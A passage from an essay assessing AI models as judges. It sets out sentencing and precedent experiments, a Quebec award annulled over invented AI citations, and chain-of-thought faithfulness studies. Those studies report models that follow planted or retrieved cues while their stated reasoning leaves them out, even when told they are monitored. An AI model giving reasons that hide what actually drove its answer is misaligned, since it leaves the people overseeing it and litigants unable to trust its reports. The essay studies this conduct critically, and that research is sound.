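GPT-4o made 100 decisions across the four versions. The table shows the share that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

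| Precedent and defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours conviction, sympathetic defendant | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Favours conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Favours reversal, sympathetic defendant | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Favours reversal, unsympathetic defendant | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The largest disagreement is in the first row. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was Horvat, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while most of the judges overturned it. The model followed the precedent more closely, but this doesn't settle whether the judges showed wisdom or favouritism.

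In the bottom half of the table, where the precedent pointed to reversal, GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions. If the precedent is treated as the answer key, GPT-4o scores about 61% across all four versions, the students about 66% and the judges about 42%. A program that upheld every conviction without reading the file would score 50%, only 11 points below GPT-4o, so Posner and Saran are generous in describing GPT-4o as applying precedent correctly. They do show that the precedent moved GPT-4o's decisions in the right direction and that the defendant's character had no significant effect on them.

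The precedent was also not really an answer key, because it was persuasive rather than binding, and a careful judge could have ruled either way in any of the four versions. The experiment measures how much a precedent influences a decision.

GPT-4o also could not recover a point it had left out of its summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. In 12 of 14 further tests, with different models and temperature settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1, which at one setting tended to do the opposite of what the precedent suggested. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were closer to the students' but still differed from them by 33 percentage points on average, compared with about 60 for the judges'.

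In eight of those tests the model received the full documents, and the defendant's character made a difference in four, once in favour of the unsympathetic man. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle signs of character that GPT-4o would have needed. This doesn't fit their set-up very well, because those signs appeared in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, and GPT-4o received both word for word.

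Small changes to the instructions also affected the results. When the researchers told GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy, the defendant's character still had no significant effect, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, it followed the precedent more closely. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a court that rewrote the prompt would need to test the model again.

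### The choice-of-law case

Judges don't ordinarily handle war crimes, so Posner and Saran chose a car accident for their second experiment. They took the case from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 US federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. Beatrice Parker was severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court had already valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the whole sum, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

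Some judges sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident. The others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers read South Dakota's precedents as meaning the state where both parties lived when the accident happened. The two rules always pointed to different states, because either two Nebraskans crashed in Kansas or two Kansans crashed in Nebraska. The designers also varied which party deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. That gave eight versions, each with one answer that the designers counted as correct.

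In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the complete documents and ran each version 25 times. GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it in 52% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

The judges' 52% combines two groups of very different sizes. In Wyoming, 10 of 13 judges (77%) followed the rule, while in South Dakota, 22 of the 48 judges who applied the standard (46%) reached the designers' answer. Two equal groups with the same success rates would have averaged about 61%. The difference between the rule and the standard was not statistically significant. A 2021 draft of *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann) reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but the published version describes the evidence as weak at best.

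One pattern in the judges' departures from the designers' answer is a reluctance to apply the cap. If all the judges had followed that answer, 46% would have capped Parker's damages, but only 31% did. Posner and Saran call this cap aversion and think it may reflect a view that an injured person should receive full compensation whether or not she is likeable. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, which gives this explanation some support outside the experiment. In Wyoming, both of the judges who avoided a cap that the rule required said a public policy exception allowed them to.

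Cap aversion does not explain all the errors, however, and with so few judges it may be chance. According to the paper's appendix, 9 of the 28 judges who should have applied the cap did so (32%), as did 10 of the 33 who should not have (30%). A judge who disliked caps would not have imposed one on Parker without being told to.

Confusion explains part of this. Of the 26 judges in South Dakota who departed from the designers' answer, 14 wrote that the parties lived in different states. They did by the time of the trial, because Rodgers had moved after the accident, but the law depends on where they lived when it happened. This was a plain mistake, and GPT-5 never made it. Klerman and Spamann add, in a summary for Lutzi's blog post *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023), that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the place of the accident instead.

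Some of the other judges in South Dakota may not have been wrong. Under the standard, a court considers where the injury and the conduct took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. According to an official comment, a shared home state is "likely" to have the strongest connection on the question of damages, which leaves room for exceptions. One judge who was marked as mistaken in the experiment chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment had all taken place there. Posner and Saran doubt that such a ruling is necessarily an error. If it isn't, GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows that it agreed with the designers every time on a question about which competent lawyers can differ.

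The safest comparison is therefore under Wyoming's rule, where the correct answer is hardly in doubt. GPT-5 was right 100 times out of 100, compared with 10 of the 13 judges. GPT-5 still did better, but 13 judges are too few to say by how much.

Even when a rule is clear, the correct ruling can depend on the date. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019. A model that applied current law would have had no basis for treating the two states differently on damages. To check for this, Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 whether Kansas had a cap after it had read the file, and it answered from the file each time. They also asked where the materials came from, in case it had learned the expected results from the original paper. It could not identify the source, and several times it confidently named the wrong scholar.

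Seven other models decided the same case, with mixed results.

| Decider | Followed the designers' answer | Pattern in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | More errors under the standard |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Every error avoided the cap |
| o4-mini | 79% | Errors varied with the place of the accident |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | More errors under the standard; some avoided the cap |
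| Human judges | 52% | More errors under the standard; some avoided the cap |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Some avoided the cap |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Always wrong under the rule, never under the standard |

GPT-4.1 seems to have chosen the parties' home state whatever the law required. It would have scored perfectly on a test set only in South Dakota, which would have hidden its inability to follow Wyoming's simpler law. All 21 of GPT-4o's errors also followed a pattern, giving Parker full compensation when the designers' answer was to cap it. The newest models in the comparison showed neither fault. Posner and Saran's results therefore suggest that, given agreed facts and a clear file, a strong model will follow the law at least as reliably as a judge working alone under time pressure.

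That last condition matters because the judges had no clerk, no colleagues to consult and less than an hour, while GPT-5 needed neither help nor more time. The 200 runs are one model's answers to eight versions of a single case, and Posner and Saran accept that repeating a run is more like asking the same person again than asking somebody new. The repetitions are good evidence that GPT-5 would give these answers again, but very little evidence of how it would decide a dispute over a will or a patent. The 100 runs of GPT-4o have the same limit, and even their repeatability is doubtful, since 24 came out differently when the researchers later repeated all of them with the same seeds.

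In some cases, the law allows two answers, and no test of legal accuracy can decide between them. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of such close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". His preference is about who should decide, and it would hold even if an AI judge chose between the two answers without any bias.

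### The average of 123 judges

Sentencing has no single correct answer, because the law usually gives the judge a range of sentences. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), published in *Justice Quarterly*, Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon used the average sentence from 123 retired judges as their benchmark. The judges sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The researchers gave the same cases to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, with three kinds of prompt: a bare question, a question with worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step.

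The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and every model came closer to the judges' average than the judges typically did. Perry and colleagues accept that nobody knows the correct sentence and call the average a conservative benchmark. They argue that a model that beats the judges even by this minimal standard must be closer to any plausible correct answer, and conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than humans.

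The result is striking, but the argument from it depends on an assumption about how judges err. If five judges sentence the same offender to 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 years, their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2 years. A model's sentence of 5 years would differ from it by only 1 year, so by this measure the model is more accurate than the judges.

If the right sentence is 6 years, the model is off by 1 year and the judges by an average of 2, so the conclusion holds. But suppose the right sentence is 9 years, because most of the judges underrated the harm to the victim. Then the judges are off by an average of 3 years and the model by 4. The model is closer than the typical judge to the average sentence but further from the right one. The benchmark also ranks the judge who gave 9 years joint last, although that sentence was exactly right.

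Averaging removes the mistakes that differ from judge to judge, because sentences that are too harsh offset those that are too lenient, but it keeps any mistake the judges share. In the second example, even a program that returned exactly 6 years would be off by 3, no better than the judges whose sentences it averaged. So the case for Perry and colleagues' benchmark is good where judges scatter on both sides of the right sentence but poor where they lean the same way, and we can't tell which is happening from the sentences alone.

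Models may also do well on this measure without much legal skill. A thoughtful judge with unusual views will miss the average, while a model trained on the writing of a great many people may settle near it. This does not always happen, though. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) measures how far models and survey respondents fall from the average human answer. The typical respondent missed it by 21 to 23 percentage points, GPT-4.1 by 19.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 by 22.9. The study did not involve judges or sentences, but its results are a reason not to assume that a model will match a crowd better than individual people do.

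A program could get a perfect score on the sentencing benchmark by returning the judges' average every time. Suppose nearly all judges of some period gave much shorter sentences for rape when the victim was married to the attacker. Their average would include this leniency, and the program would apply it to every such case with no measured error. A judge who refused to apply it would look like the least accurate on the bench.

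## Right results and justified reasons

Accuracy concerns only whether a judge reaches the right result. A judge also has to give reasons, which can be bad even when the result is right, or good even when the judge decided on some other ground. Anyone who trusts an AI judge because its rulings read well is relying on its stated reasons, so it matters what those reasons are evidence of.

### The result, the reasons and the cause

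Suppose the judge in the bathroom dispute orders the owner to pay the builder £2,800. That order is the result. It would be justified if a £200 seal caused the leak, the builder therefore substantially performed the contract, and the law gives the owner only the cost of a new seal. Those reasons would justify the order even if nobody wrote them down. The stated reasons are those the judge gives in the written judgment. The causes are what led the judge to find for the builder, which might be the evidence about the seal or the owner's rudeness in court.

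A ruling can be right by luck. *The Judgment Intuitive*, by the Texas federal judge Joseph Hutcheson (1929), describes Judge Bridlegoose, a character from Rabelais who reads all the papers and then rolls dice to decide. If the builder wins the roll, the result is right and good reasons for it exist, but they had nothing to do with the decision. The next builder with the same evidence could easily lose. A test on many clear cases would expose Bridlegoose, because he would get about half of them wrong, but it would miss a judge who followed the evidence in clear cases and rolled dice only in close ones.

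If Bridlegoose had a clever clerk who wrote the opinion after each roll of the dice, the clerk could justify a correct ruling with reasons that were true, relevant and sufficient, even though the explanation would not be faithful. If the ruling were wrong in a clear case, the clerk would have to misstate the evidence or the law, and a careful reader might notice. In a close case, the clerk could write a respectable opinion for either side. A duty to give reasons therefore exposes many bad decisions in clear cases but very few in close ones.

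A judge who dislikes the owner is harder to catch than Bridlegoose. This judge finds for the builder out of irritation, then writes the opinion a conscientious colleague would have written. The owner has a complaint if the judge would have ruled for a polite owner in the same case, because the owner then lost £2,800 for being rude. Otherwise, the dislike made no difference to the result. Nobody could tell which was true by reading the judgment.

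Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments with serving Chinese judges and found that they used several methods to justify decisions that improper factors had influenced. The judges read legal standards strategically, adjusted which law applied, found or denied causation, and drew different conclusions from the facts. A judge could use all of these methods in the bathroom dispute, since "substantially performed" can be read strictly or loosely and the parties disagree about the leak.

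### What reasons are for

Written reasons help later courts and litigants, and the real cause of a decision usually matters least for this purpose. A court that reads the judgment in the builder's case learns that an isolated, cheap-to-fix defect does not defeat a claim for the price. It can apply that point without knowing that the first judge was irritated.

Leaving a cause out of a judgment's reasons can matter even when the cause is respectable. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) nevertheless found that precedent significantly influenced the judges in their experiment, who usually opened the earlier cases before the statutes and spent longer on them. The judges rarely mentioned the precedent in their reasons. A lawyer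 who read such judgments to prepare for a later case would not learn which earlier decision to argue about.

Reasons also make an appeal possible. Whatever the judge's motive, an appeal court can check whether the evidence supports the stated findings and whether the law is right. But it cannot correct for the judge's dislike of a party if that dislike left no trace. The owner who lost can likewise learn from a sound opinion what the law requires and what evidence was missing, but not that the judge was biased. The owner may then pay for a better expert report when the only real ground of appeal was the bias.

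The last purpose is to discipline the person deciding, which depends heavily on who writes the reasons and when. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave Chinese judges a case containing material meant to make them dislike the defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than those who decided straight away. A compulsory pause had a similar effect, so the benefit may come mostly from taking time to think. When judges delegated the writing, as they might to a law clerk, the bias became stronger.

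Liu's result suggests a risk in AI drafting, although Liu did not test it. If the judge decides first and software writes the reasons afterwards, appeal courts and later litigants still get most of the benefit of written reasons, but the judge may not.

### An award with invented authorities

This loss was central to the best-known case so far about AI and reasons, the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman, a company that provided adult care for a public health authority in Montreal, claimed about C$1,225,000 for nearly three years in which beds were available but no client had yet arrived. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The contract gave Osman's side 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but it did not send one until August 2024.

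The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard argument for half a day and dismissed the claim as too late. Osman's side had argued that the deadline was unlawful, because Quebec's Civil Code forbids people to agree on their own limitation periods and the ordinary period for a contract claim is three years. Jeanniot answered that the deadline was a "forfeiture" clause, which is different from a limitation period and valid if clear and freely negotiated. He supported this by citing a scholarly article, three court decisions and an arbitral award. None of these existed, and the reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases.

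On 22 April 2026 the court annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, this was the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

The result was defensible. In 2012 the Quebec Court of Appeal had enforced a 120-day notice clause against a building contractor and rejected the same Civil Code argument. It held that a contractor who misses the deadline never acquires a right to sue, so there is no limitation period for the clause to shorten. The Quebec Superior Court relied on this decision when it refused to annul the award on grounds of public policy. Jeanniot had reached his result on a different theory, for which he cited invented cases. The Superior Court also remarked that a forfeiture has to come from legislation, so his theory was probably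 wrong.

The court objected to how Jeanniot had produced the award. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide, and the award must reflect the arbitrator's opinion alone. The court quoted the Court of Appeal's earlier remark that "it is often only by attempting to provide reasons" that a judge discovers a first impression was mistaken. It concluded that the chosen arbitrator must draft the decision personally. Clerks, research assistants and translation tools may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons. Since every legal authority that Jeanniot himself had relied on was fictitious, the court found it more likely than not that he had delegated his authority and given up checking the outcome.

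Jeanniot gave a different account. According to Mayer Brown, he told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award from his own assessment, then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities and did not check them. If this is true, the AI supplied some of the stated reasons but did not affect the result, and the court's inference goes too far. Invented citations are strong evidence that nobody checked the reasons, but much weaker evidence about who made the decision.

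The annulment is still easy to defend if the arbitrator's version is accepted. If he had looked for a real case saying that a contract can create a forfeiture, he might have found that it can't and had to think again. The court needed only to find that a party could reasonably believe proper checking would have made him reconsider. He might well have reached the same result through the 2012 decision, but Osman was entitled to an arbitrator who had done that checking.

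The court limited its ruling in several ways. Using AI is not in itself a ground for annulment, and an award might survive if the AI's part was minimal or concerned a less important point. A court hearing an appeal, which can examine whether a decision is correct, might uphold a correct one despite the same fault. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reads the judgment as permitting an AI-drafted award if the arbitrator has verified the authorities. That reading is plausible, but it is somewhat at odds with the court's statement that the arbitrator must do the drafting. The ruling also depends on what the parties had agreed. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* notes that parties who had asked for an AI decision would have very little basis for objecting to one.

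Law360 asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without an obvious sign such as an invented case. If the tool had given Jeanniot the real 2012 decision and he had pasted it in without reading it, he would have exercised no more judgment than he did, and the award would probably have stood. As tools get better at citing real cases, such delegation will become harder to prove.

Quebec's courts have since made rules for their judges, after a newspaper reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision also contained fake cases. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that courts at every level adopted the guidelines jointly. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) explains that judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, but not for legal reasoning or to draft their reasons.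 The guidelines thus treat writing the reasons as part of deciding the case, which agrees with what Liu found.

### The judge's hunch

Human judges do not always report what led to their decisions either, and some have admitted it. After eleven years on the bench, Hutcheson described how he decided difficult cases. He reviewed all the material, thought it over and waited for a hunch, an "intuitive flash of understanding" that connected the question to the decision. The opinion, which he called the "apologia" for the decision, came afterwards. He agreed with another writer that a judge works backwards from a desirable conclusion to legal premises that will support it.

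In one patent case, the parties disagreed about whether a device was a true invention or only a mechanical improvement. Hutcheson waited until he felt that it was an invention, then wrote an opinion so full of legal argument that both lawyers accepted it, though only one of them believed in hunches. He had also known judges who reached the soundest decisions but explained them badly. Appeal courts upheld their results, but hardly ever for the reasons they gave.

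Hutcheson's hunches, unlike a roll of the dice, came after he had studied the evidence, and he believed that training and experience had shaped them. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) similarly treats good intuition as a skill that repeatedly leads a person to the right path. This is a reasonable defence of hunches that respond to the evidence, but a judge may not be able to tell them from hunches that don't. Hutcheson wrote that once the case is decided, the route to the decision "becomes wholly lost to view", and a dislike of the owner could feel just like an insight about the seal.

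He also wrote that a judge must at least appear reasonable, and feels uncomfortable without a legal category that supports the result. That discomfort probably keeps judges from acting on some bad hunches in clear cases, but in close cases a suitable category is usually available.

The war-crimes experiment offers harder evidence. Sympathy swayed the judges, but Spamann and Klöhn found no mention of the defendants' personal characteristics in the judges' written reasons, which discussed precedent, other legal points and policy. According to Posner and Saran, 61% of the judges mentioned the precedent, which had no detectable effect on their votes. Mentioning it was not necessarily dishonest, since a judge can cite a precedent to explain why it should not be followed. But the 31 explanations would have given a reader quite the wrong idea of why some judges upheld the conviction and others reversed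 it.

GPT-4o's explanations looked better than the judges'. It cited the precedent in 99% of its decisions and the statute in 76%, while 34% of judges cited the statute. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, perhaps because they had less than an hour. GPT-4o never did this in 100 decisions.

However, GPT-4o's explanations were not always a good guide to its decisions. When a prompt about sympathy removed the precedent's effect on its rulings, GPT-4o still cited the precedent in 89% of runs. Anyone who read only those opinions would have thought GPT-4o followed precedent carefully, just as they might have thought the judges did.

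### Planting a cue

Researchers can study this gap more closely in a language model than in a judge, because they can give the model the same question twice, with and without one extra detail. They record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask the question again with a cue that points to a particular option. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the professor. If the answer changed in 40 cases out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 10 of those 40, the model would score 25% for faithfulness.

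Anthropic used this design in a 2025 study of reasoning models, which produce a reasoning trace. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the study. The six kinds of hint included a suggestion from the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and information that the model was not supposed to have. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and detail are not evidence of candour. Training the models to get right answers improved their faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off.

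Both of those models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A court could therefore look for faithfulness when choosing a system. The figures are only approximate, though, because Young found in related work that three ways of marking the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

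Another of Young's results matters more for courts. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The gap may also be partly because final answers are shorter and leave more out. Either way, the parties to a lawsuit would normally receive the final answer, which is less informative than the trace.

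Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, used material that was closer to a court file than a multiple-choice question with a professor's opinion attached is. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. Sometimes a summary stated the preference outright, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. The information was either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had retrieved.

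Gema and colleagues counted how often the answer matched the preference, and how often the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. This is a stricter test than looking for any mention of the cue, since a model can mention the user's politics once and never connect them with its answer. They then calculated the share of all cases in which the answer matched and the reasoning was silent:

silent adoption = matching rate × (1 − rate of acknowledgement among matches)

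If half the answers match and the reasoning acknowledges this in 40% of those, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

All 15 models acknowledged the influence less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. All 15 also acknowledged it less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the preference came from a retrieved document than when it was in the user's message. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

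Only two sides were available and the answers matched the preferred one in 43–58% of cases, so some matches were probably coincidences, where there was no influence to acknowledge. But coincidence does not easily explain why acknowledgement fell so consistently for indirect and retrieved cues. This is worrying for an AI judge, since most of what it reads about the parties would come from documents in the file. An email that happens to reveal the owner's politics is the sort of cue that the models in this study were least likely to acknowledge.

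Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether the shower's defect was serious, and also when asked whether it was trivial. Reasoning models did this less than others, but still did it.

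The reasoning steps a reader finds most important may also not be the ones that determined the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a planted cue changed the model's answer in 58 of 100 examples. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but adding the cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer.

AI graders of recorded speech show the same pattern. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), changes in a recording's loudness or emotional tone shifted the graders' verdicts, but the graders rarely mentioned the change in their explanations and mostly used general words such as "naturalness". If a court let an AI assess recorded testimony, it probably could not tell from the ruling whether speaking louder had helped a witness.

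An explanation that accurately reports how an AI reached its result might still not justify that result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares AI reasoning with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In a case about a Turkish prison, one AI analysis merged two questions that the Court treats separately: whether the restriction had a basis in law and whether its aim was legitimate. The models also gave too little weight to the prison's need for a workable security system. These errors made the explanations poor legal reasoning, even though the explanations may have been accurate reports.

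### Whether this disqualifies only the AI

Some people would exclude AI judges because their stated reasons may not be their real ones, but human judges would often fail the same test. The evidence is too weak to show whether human judges or AI models are more candid. A crude comparison favours the models, since no judge in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, while the models in Young's study acknowledged between 40% and 90% of the hints that changed their answers. However, the judges knew that sympathy was improper and were writing for a reader, whereas many of the hints were harmless and the models often acknowledged them only in their working. The models' 28.6% acknowledgement rate in final answers is a closer match. We also don't know which of the 31 judges were influenced by sympathy.

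A better argument for treating human and AI judges differently is that an opinion is more a commitment than a report of the judge's thinking. The Quebec court quoted the law professor Richard Re, who writes that people ask whether the deciding court itself has given an adequate justification, and that one supplied by a party or a commentator is no substitute. A judge who writes that the builder wins because the repair costs only 2% of the price has accepted a principle, and lawyers can hold the judge to it in later cases. A language model does not have access to its earlier ruling in the next case unless somebody puts it in the file.

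This difference is real, but a court can test for it, so it isn't a reason to exclude every AI. The court can raise the cost of the repair to 40% of the price and see whether the ruling changes as the stated reason implies. It can also give the AI earlier rulings to use in later cases. An AI judge whose decisions ignored its published reasons would fail these tests, on evidence that anyone could check. If its decisions followed those reasons, litigants would get much of what they get from a judge's commitment.

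Hidden causes in an AI may also be stranger than those in a person. Lawyers have long known that friendship, money or a sad story can sway judges, and rules make judges step aside when they have a personal interest. An AI might be swayed by a tag in a document's metadata, which nobody at a hearing would think to object to. However, a language model is easier to investigate because investigators can run the same file through it again without the tag, while a judge who hears a case twice remembers the first hearing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) turns this into a standard for AI graders that neither the decision nor the explanation should change if the evidence stays the same and only an irrelevant cue changes. The method finds only the influences that somebody thought to vary.

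Unfaithful reasons therefore do little to justify excluding AI judges as a class, but they are a strong argument against approving rulings merely because the reasons look sound. This matters most for human reviewers. A reviewer who reads a draft in favour of the builder can catch a misquoted contract or an invented case. If there are no such mistakes, the reviewer knows that the award is defensible, but not whether the system would have made the same award against a different owner.

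## Consistency, impartiality and resistance to manipulation

Impartiality concerns whether the builder would have won against a different owner. A judge is impartial if legally irrelevant facts, such as the owner's accent or politics, don't affect the ruling. A judge, or a court with many judges, is consistent if similar cases get similar rulings. A judge resists manipulation if a party can't win by exploiting the judge's quirks instead of having the better case.

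A judge can be consistent, impartial or resistant to manipulation without being all three. Bridlegoose's dice are impartial and no lawyer can influence them, but they could easily give the builder £2,800 on Monday and nothing on Tuesday in the same case. A judge who always believes builders over owners is consistent but partial. Another judge might ignore who the parties are and always reach the same result on the same file, but favour whichever brief cites more cases. A lawyer who noticed this could win bad cases by adding citations.

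### Bias and noise

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on like cases, and bias is error in one consistent direction. Over many decisions, a standard formula combines them:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the spread (the standard deviation) of the errors around that average.

Suppose we know the sentence each offender in a group deserves. We score sentencing by adding the square of the average error to the square of the errors' spread, so a lower score is better. The human judges are right on average, but their errors have a spread of 12 months, so they score 0² + 12² = 144. An AI is 10 months too harsh on average, with a spread of only 2 months, so it scores 10² + 2² = 104. The AI scores better, yet it punishes nearly everyone too harshly, while the judges are too harsh about half the time and too lenient the other half.

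The AI scores better partly because the errors are squared, which makes a 24-month mistake count four times as much as a 12-month one. If we average the plain size of the errors instead, and they follow a bell curve, the judges are off by about 9.6 months on average and the AI by 10. Someone who thinks a few terrible sentences are worse than many moderately unjust ones should prefer the AI, but that is a moral view and can't be derived from the formula. Combining several rulings also helps the judges much more than the AI. If three judges each propose a sentence and the court imposes the average, their score falls from 144 to 48, while three runs of the AI still score about 101.

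Anyone who knew about the extra 10 months could subtract them, which would lower the AI's score to 4. But courts can't measure this kind of bias directly, because they have no set of correct sentences to compare the AI's with. They can measure noise by comparing decisions with one another. They can also run a paired-case test, which changes one irrelevant fact, such as the offender's sex, to see whether the sentence changes. This test would detect 10 extra months if the AI added them only for men, but not if it added them for everyone, so a court could buy this AI after it had passed every available test.

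If every court used the same model, its errors would be repeated in all of them. Among 1,000 offenders, human judges' errors would mostly cancel out, leaving the total time served within a few hundred months of the right figure, while the AI would add about 10,000 months, or more than 800 years. The cancelling doesn't help an offender who serves a year too long, but that offender's lawyer can at least point to a lighter sentence in a similar case, which wouldn't exist if the same model decided every sentence.

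### How much human judges differ

The assumed spread of 12 months may understate how much judges differ. Asylum decisions in the United States show how large the differences can be. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a non-profit organisation that publishes court data, covers six years of decisions. In San Francisco one judge granted 97.1% of claims and another 4.8%. In New York the range was from 92.4% to 2.6%. TRAC found a similar gap in New York in 2007, with one judge denying 91.6% of claims and some colleagues only 9.5%.

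Part of the difference between judges comes from the cases they hear. Some hear more detained applicants or more people without lawyers, and applicants' nationality matters a good deal. In *Refugee Roulette*, Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007) partly controlled for this by comparing adjudicators in the same office who heard many applicants from the same country, and they still found large disparities. They concluded that the most important moment in many asylum cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the file to an adjudicator.

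Judges can also shift in the same direction. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) found that three-quarters of the 130 judges who had decided cases throughout the previous six years denied a larger share of claims than they had at the start, typically by 28 percentage points. Policy and caseloads changed over the same period, so this doesn't prove that the judges erred. But it does mean that human mistakes are not always independent, although the sentencing example assumed they were.

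Federal sentencing shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. After a 2005 Supreme Court ruling made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that variation among judges grew in 25 of the 30 cities it studied. In Atlanta, the median drug sentence was 144 months for the most severe judge and 54 months for the most lenient, according to a comparison discussed by Marquette Law School. The comparison did not adjust for the seriousness of the cases, so it overstates the judges' effect if the more severe judge happened to get more serious cases.

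None of these figures shows which judges are right. One could make San Francisco's asylum decisions uniform by ordering every judge to deny 95% of claims. Schoenholtz and colleagues rejected quotas and recommended better training and stronger appeals. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky went further and thought some inconsistency may have to be tolerated, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. His caution also applies to AI judges, since the surest way to get uniform rulings is to have one decider make them all.

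The most famous evidence that judges rule arbitrarily is weaker than its reputation suggests. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests just after a food break, and that the rate fell almost to zero before the next one, which people often cite as proof that hungry judges are harsh. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that year that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

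Glöckner later used simulations to offer another explanation. Favourable rulings take longer, so a board that avoids starting a long case just before lunch will produce a run of refusals even if hunger doesn't affect its decisions. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect. Hunger may have had some influence, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 65% to nearly nothing. The asylum figures are much better evidence that the choice of judge matters.

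### Asking a model twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same legal question. They used 500 questions taken from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. Each question had three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They put every question to three models 20 times each, at a temperature of zero, and called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

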